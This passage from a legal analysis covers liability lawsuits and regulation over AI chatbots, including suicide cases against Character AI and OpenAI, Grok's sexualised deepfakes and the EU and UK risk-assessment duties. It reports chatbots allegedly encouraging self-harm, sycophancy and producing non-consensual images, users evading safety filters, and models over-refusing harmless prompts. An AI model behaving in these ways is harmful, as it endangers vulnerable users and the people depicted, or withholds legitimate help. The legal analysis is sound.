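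This threshold is low because the risk only has to be general. Garcia did not need to show that anyone could have predicted her son's death, but she would still have had to prove carelessness and causation at trial. The case also concerned safeguards that the app allegedly lacked, such as age checks, so the court had no reason to consider what a developer owes its users when it relaxes a filter that works.

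The claim that Google had aided and abetted the company required actual knowledge. Garcia alleged that Google employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, from which the app's model descended, and that Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public for safety reasons. The court held that these allegations, if true, went beyond ignoring red flags and could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. Plaintiffs can therefore use a company's research into a danger as evidence that it knew of the danger.

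The court let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. It also treated the app as a product, but only for claims that arose from its design, not from the ideas its characters expressed. It dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The case settled before any court tested the allegations, according to Mondaq's guide. A settlement is not a finding of fault, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind courts in other states. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that such interim victories may give plaintiffs "false hope", though it also considers the opposite outcome, that such lawsuits overwhelm the AI industry.

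### The cases against OpenAI

The allegations in the Raine family's lawsuit are still disputed. In February 2026 a California court coordinated the case with eleven others against OpenAI so that one judge can handle their common questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which covered the first eight cases. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The coordination order didn't address the merits. In early 2026 the court had not ruled on duty, defect or causation in the Raine case, and it seems not to have done so since.

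Four of the eight plaintiffs claim negligence per se, which treats the breach of a safety law as carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This means they don't have to argue about what a careful developer would have foreseen, but deliberate encouragement may be harder to prove than foreseeability. OpenAI's written rules prohibited encouraging self-harm, and failing to enforce them does not clearly show that the company intended the result.

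A lawsuit filed in April 2026 comes closer to alleging actual knowledge of a particular danger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes the complaint of Jane Doe, whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to stalk her. She says that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated it, and that an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Doe reported him to OpenAI in November, and she says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges over bomb threats and assault.

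Doe's main theory is negligent entrustment, which lawyers more often apply to someone who lends a car to a known drunk driver. If her allegations are true, OpenAI had a warning about one man and one potential victim, so it didn't have to predict how millions of strangers would behave. She also claims more broadly that OpenAI designed GPT-4o without earlier safeguards that had required the chatbot to reject false premises. To prove that, she would need the kind of before-and-after evidence still missing in the Raine case.

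Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 on claims including product liability and failure to warn. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found large identical passages in the eight complaints, so the complaints are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones.

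The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), they allege that OpenAI advertised a safe product but made design choices that put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. The states cite sycophantic models, safeguards that users could easily get around and warnings from whistleblowers. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

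In a deception claim, a state generally has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead customers, which can be easier than proving that the company should have foreseen one user's death. OpenAI's knowledge still matters, because a reassuring statement looks worse if the company knew of the danger. But general assurances may be too vague to count as promises. Mondaq's guide reports that courts have not accepted a broad duty of care based on a company's public commitment to safety.

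### The cases against xAI

The plaintiffs suing over photographs that Grok edited can more easily argue that the harm was foreseeable, because the press had described the same abuse months earlier. So far, the courts have mostly dealt with where the cases should be heard.

A South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action in California on January 23, 2026, after Grok publicly posted an altered picture showing her in a bikini. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the suit's eleven claims, which include product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and defamation. She says X refused to remove the picture when she complained. Her lawyers also allege that xAI did no proper red-teaming, and quote a published system prompt that told Grok it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" outside certain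 listed policies.

That line is good evidence that xAI chose to permit sexual material, but weaker evidence that it meant Grok to undress real people, because the same words would permit an erotic story about invented adults. The lawyers read the line as an instruction to fulfil any sexual request, which ignores the exception for listed policies.

On September 28 a federal judge refused to pause a proposed class action over Grok's deepfakes or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, separately sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service barred her from suing in New York, and on October 20 a Texas judge let the company's case proceed (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*).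 Neither ruling decided whether xAI is liable for the images.

The type of injury could matter more than foreseeability in some states. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the gambling company DraftKings had designed an addictive product, because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Most of the women whose pictures Grok altered suffered humiliation and distress, so they may do better with privacy or defamation claims, which don't require a physical injury.

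The table gives the standing of the main American cases in early December 2026.

| Case | Filed | Main claims | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | 2024 | Negligence, design defect, failure to warn | Ruling on dismissal in May 2025, then settlement |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn | Allegation, coordinated with similar cases |
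| St. Clair v. xAI | January 2026 | Sexualised images of her | Allegation, with a separate dispute over where she may sue |
| Class action against xAI | January 2026 | Eleven claims, including negligence and privacy | Allegation |
| Tennessee teenagers v. xAI | March 2026 | Abuse images made from pictures of three teenagers | Allegation |
| Baltimore v. xAI | March 2026 | Consumer protection | Allegation |
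| Doe v. OpenAI | April 2026 | Negligent entrustment, design defect, failure to warn | Allegation |
| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | Product liability, failure to warn | Allegation |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Deceptive safety claims, children's data | Allegation |

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Courts have read it broadly, and it has largely shielded social media companies from lawsuits, according to *Social Media Giants on Trial in California as Courts Revisit Tech Immunity* (Batt, 2026). A chatbot developer could argue that its model draws on text other people wrote and follows the user's instructions. xAI could add that users supplied the photograph and the idea of undressing the person in it.

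No other person wrote ChatGPT's answers or drew Grok's pictures, which is the obvious objection to the defence that a company only hosts other people's content. X may be only a host when a user uploads a fake made elsewhere, but xAI's own software produced the images at issue here. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) considers the defence highly unlikely to succeed.

Publishing other people's posts has not always protected social media companies from liability. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user, and the trial judge upheld the verdict on June 9, 2026. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. Meta expects to win on appeal. However, in November a California appeals court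 refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies, according to Curley (2026) in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### The First Amendment and the mushroom book

The free-speech defence is stronger. It relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people went foraging with an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a kind that the book described as safe, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not liable. The court reasoned that a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not, and that authors might avoid useful subjects if a mistake could ruin them.

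FIRE, an American free-speech group, argues that broad liability would lead AI developers to block whole subjects in their chatbots because, unlike newspapers, they can't check every sentence before publication. Users would then lose help with identifying a cavity or choosing chemicals to clean a bathroom. FIRE cites *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a damages award can violate the First Amendment just as a statute can. It also cites the case of a mother who blamed the game *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide. She lost because the alleged harm came from the game's stories and not from the physical game.

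This fear is reasonable. Some current models already refuse up to a third of the harmless prompts in one hard test. Lawsuits would give developers another reason to prefer refusals, because users are more likely to sue over an injury than over a harmless question that went unanswered.

However, liability doesn't have to be that broad. Under Hand's formula, a court can count needless refusals as part of the burden of a precaution. Some of the duties that plaintiffs propose, such as checking users' ages or acting on a stalking victim's report, would hardly affect ordinary answers about topics like mushrooms. FIRE itself accepts that chatbots serve several functions, including search engine, companion and agent, and that these may not deserve the same protection.

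Chatbots also differ from books in ways that matter to the precedent. A publisher prints the same text for everyone, while a chatbot writes each reply for one person, based partly on what that person has confided. The court in *Winter* treated aeronautical charts as closer to a compass than a book, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

In *Garcia*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining what made a language model's words expressive. The court drew on a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about algorithms that remove posts. She suggested that an algorithm people write to exclude a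 particular message carries out their expressive choice, but that if they leave the judgment to a language model, it is less clear that any human has chosen a message.

Under her distinction, xAI's instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims looks more like a human editorial choice than a change in a reward signal does. Oddly, a developer that asks for offensive speech more deliberately could make that speech easier to foresee while strengthening its own claim that the First Amendment protects it. American law also permits most hateful speech, so a person who reads an antisemitic post usually has no claim, even if the post was foreseeable. People whom Grok described or threatened by name would have a stronger case.

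*Garcia* and the Instagram verdict both depend on a distinction between design and content, which is also difficult to draw for a chatbot. An age check is clearly part of the design. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it results from training but reaches the user only as words. Treating every tendency of a model as design would leave little of the First Amendment defence, while product liability would cover little if every harmful reply counted as content. Appeals courts have not yet settled where the line falls.

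### Misuse and other people's crimes

Developers also argue that somebody else caused the harm. OpenAI has said that Adam Raine broke its terms of use and got around its safety filters. It has also asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Defendants in suicide cases can also point to earlier illness or other pressures in the person's life.

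The argument is persuasive when the information is ordinary or when a user has worked hard to defeat a filter. A library that lends a chemistry book is not responsible if a borrower builds a bomb, and much of what a criminal asks a chatbot looks just as harmless.

Another person's act does not normally excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that very act. A garage that leaves customers' keys in unlocked cars can't put all the blame on a thief who takes one. Users who asked Grok to undress women were doing what other users had been doing publicly since May 2025. Courts may divide fault among several parties, so both the users and xAI can be responsible.

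### The European duty to look ahead

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to look for risks before harm occurs. Every year, they must carry out a systemic-risk assessment, which identifies and analyses the serious risks of their services, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also carry out an assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission can investigate a missing or careless assessment without waiting for a victim to sue, and can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

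In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk assessments mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible danger, though it was the most obvious risk. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classified its spread as a "low risk item". On protecting minors, X mostly discussed users' ages and minors' access to the platform, neither of which addresses the risk to a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

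Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess, and she rejects the possible defence that a different company, xAI, developed it. She bases this on the legal and technical links between X and xAI, and she distinguishes three variants of Grok. Her conclusion is a scholar's reading of the law, and the Commission has not yet confirmed it. She also wrongly presents the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children as a minimum count, but her finding about the reports doesn't depend on that number.

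X's 2026 report treats synthetic intimate imagery mostly as a problem from outside the platform, but it acknowledges that AI features can make such imagery cheaper to produce. Scott and Jahangir found that Google's assessment was more specific about chatbots. It added the risks that people would use AI when thinking about suicide and form unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

The two legal systems give companies different incentives. In the United States, a company that documents a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence, as Google's research on LaMDA showed. In the EU, failing to document the danger can itself be an offence, but this is an incentive only if the law is enforced. The Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok in late January 2026, and in early December Vergnolle still described the outcome as open.

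Other European authorities are examining the same events under different laws. In February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began an inquiry under the EU's privacy regulation. The inquiry includes the rules that require companies to build in privacy from the start and to assess risky uses of personal data in advance. That month, French police searched X's Paris offices in a criminal investigation that covers sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. Prosecutors summoned Musk in April, but he did not appear.

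An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect on December 2, 2026, as part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A ban leaves much less room to argue about foreseeability, because legislators have already decided that the harm is predictable enough to outlaw the tool. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones. Her objection is fair about X, but the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, and many nudification apps are far too small to qualify.

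### Canada and Britain

Canada's Privacy Commissioner found in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken the country's privacy law. He expected the companies to show that their safeguards worked, which puts the burden of proof on them, as an American lawsuit would not. He can't, however, force xAI to suspend its image tool. xAI's privacy assessment left out the public @Grok account, which shows that any duty to look ahead has a limit, because a company can carry out an assessment and still miss the feature that causes the harm.

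Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026. The Online Safety Act requires a platform to assess the risk of illegal content and to reassess it before making any significant change to the service. Of the laws discussed here, this one fits loosened filters best, because a planned change triggers the duty. Adding a button that lets anyone edit a stranger's photograph seems to be a significant change, and a new instruction that makes a chatbot bolder might be one too if it makes illegal posts more likely.

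The British government also announced in January that it was bringing into force a law against creating intimate images of people without their consent, which makes individual users liable. In June Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, sued xAI for misusing her private information, alleging that Grok had made fake sexualised images of her. By October the country's data protection regulator had opened its own investigation into X and xAI.
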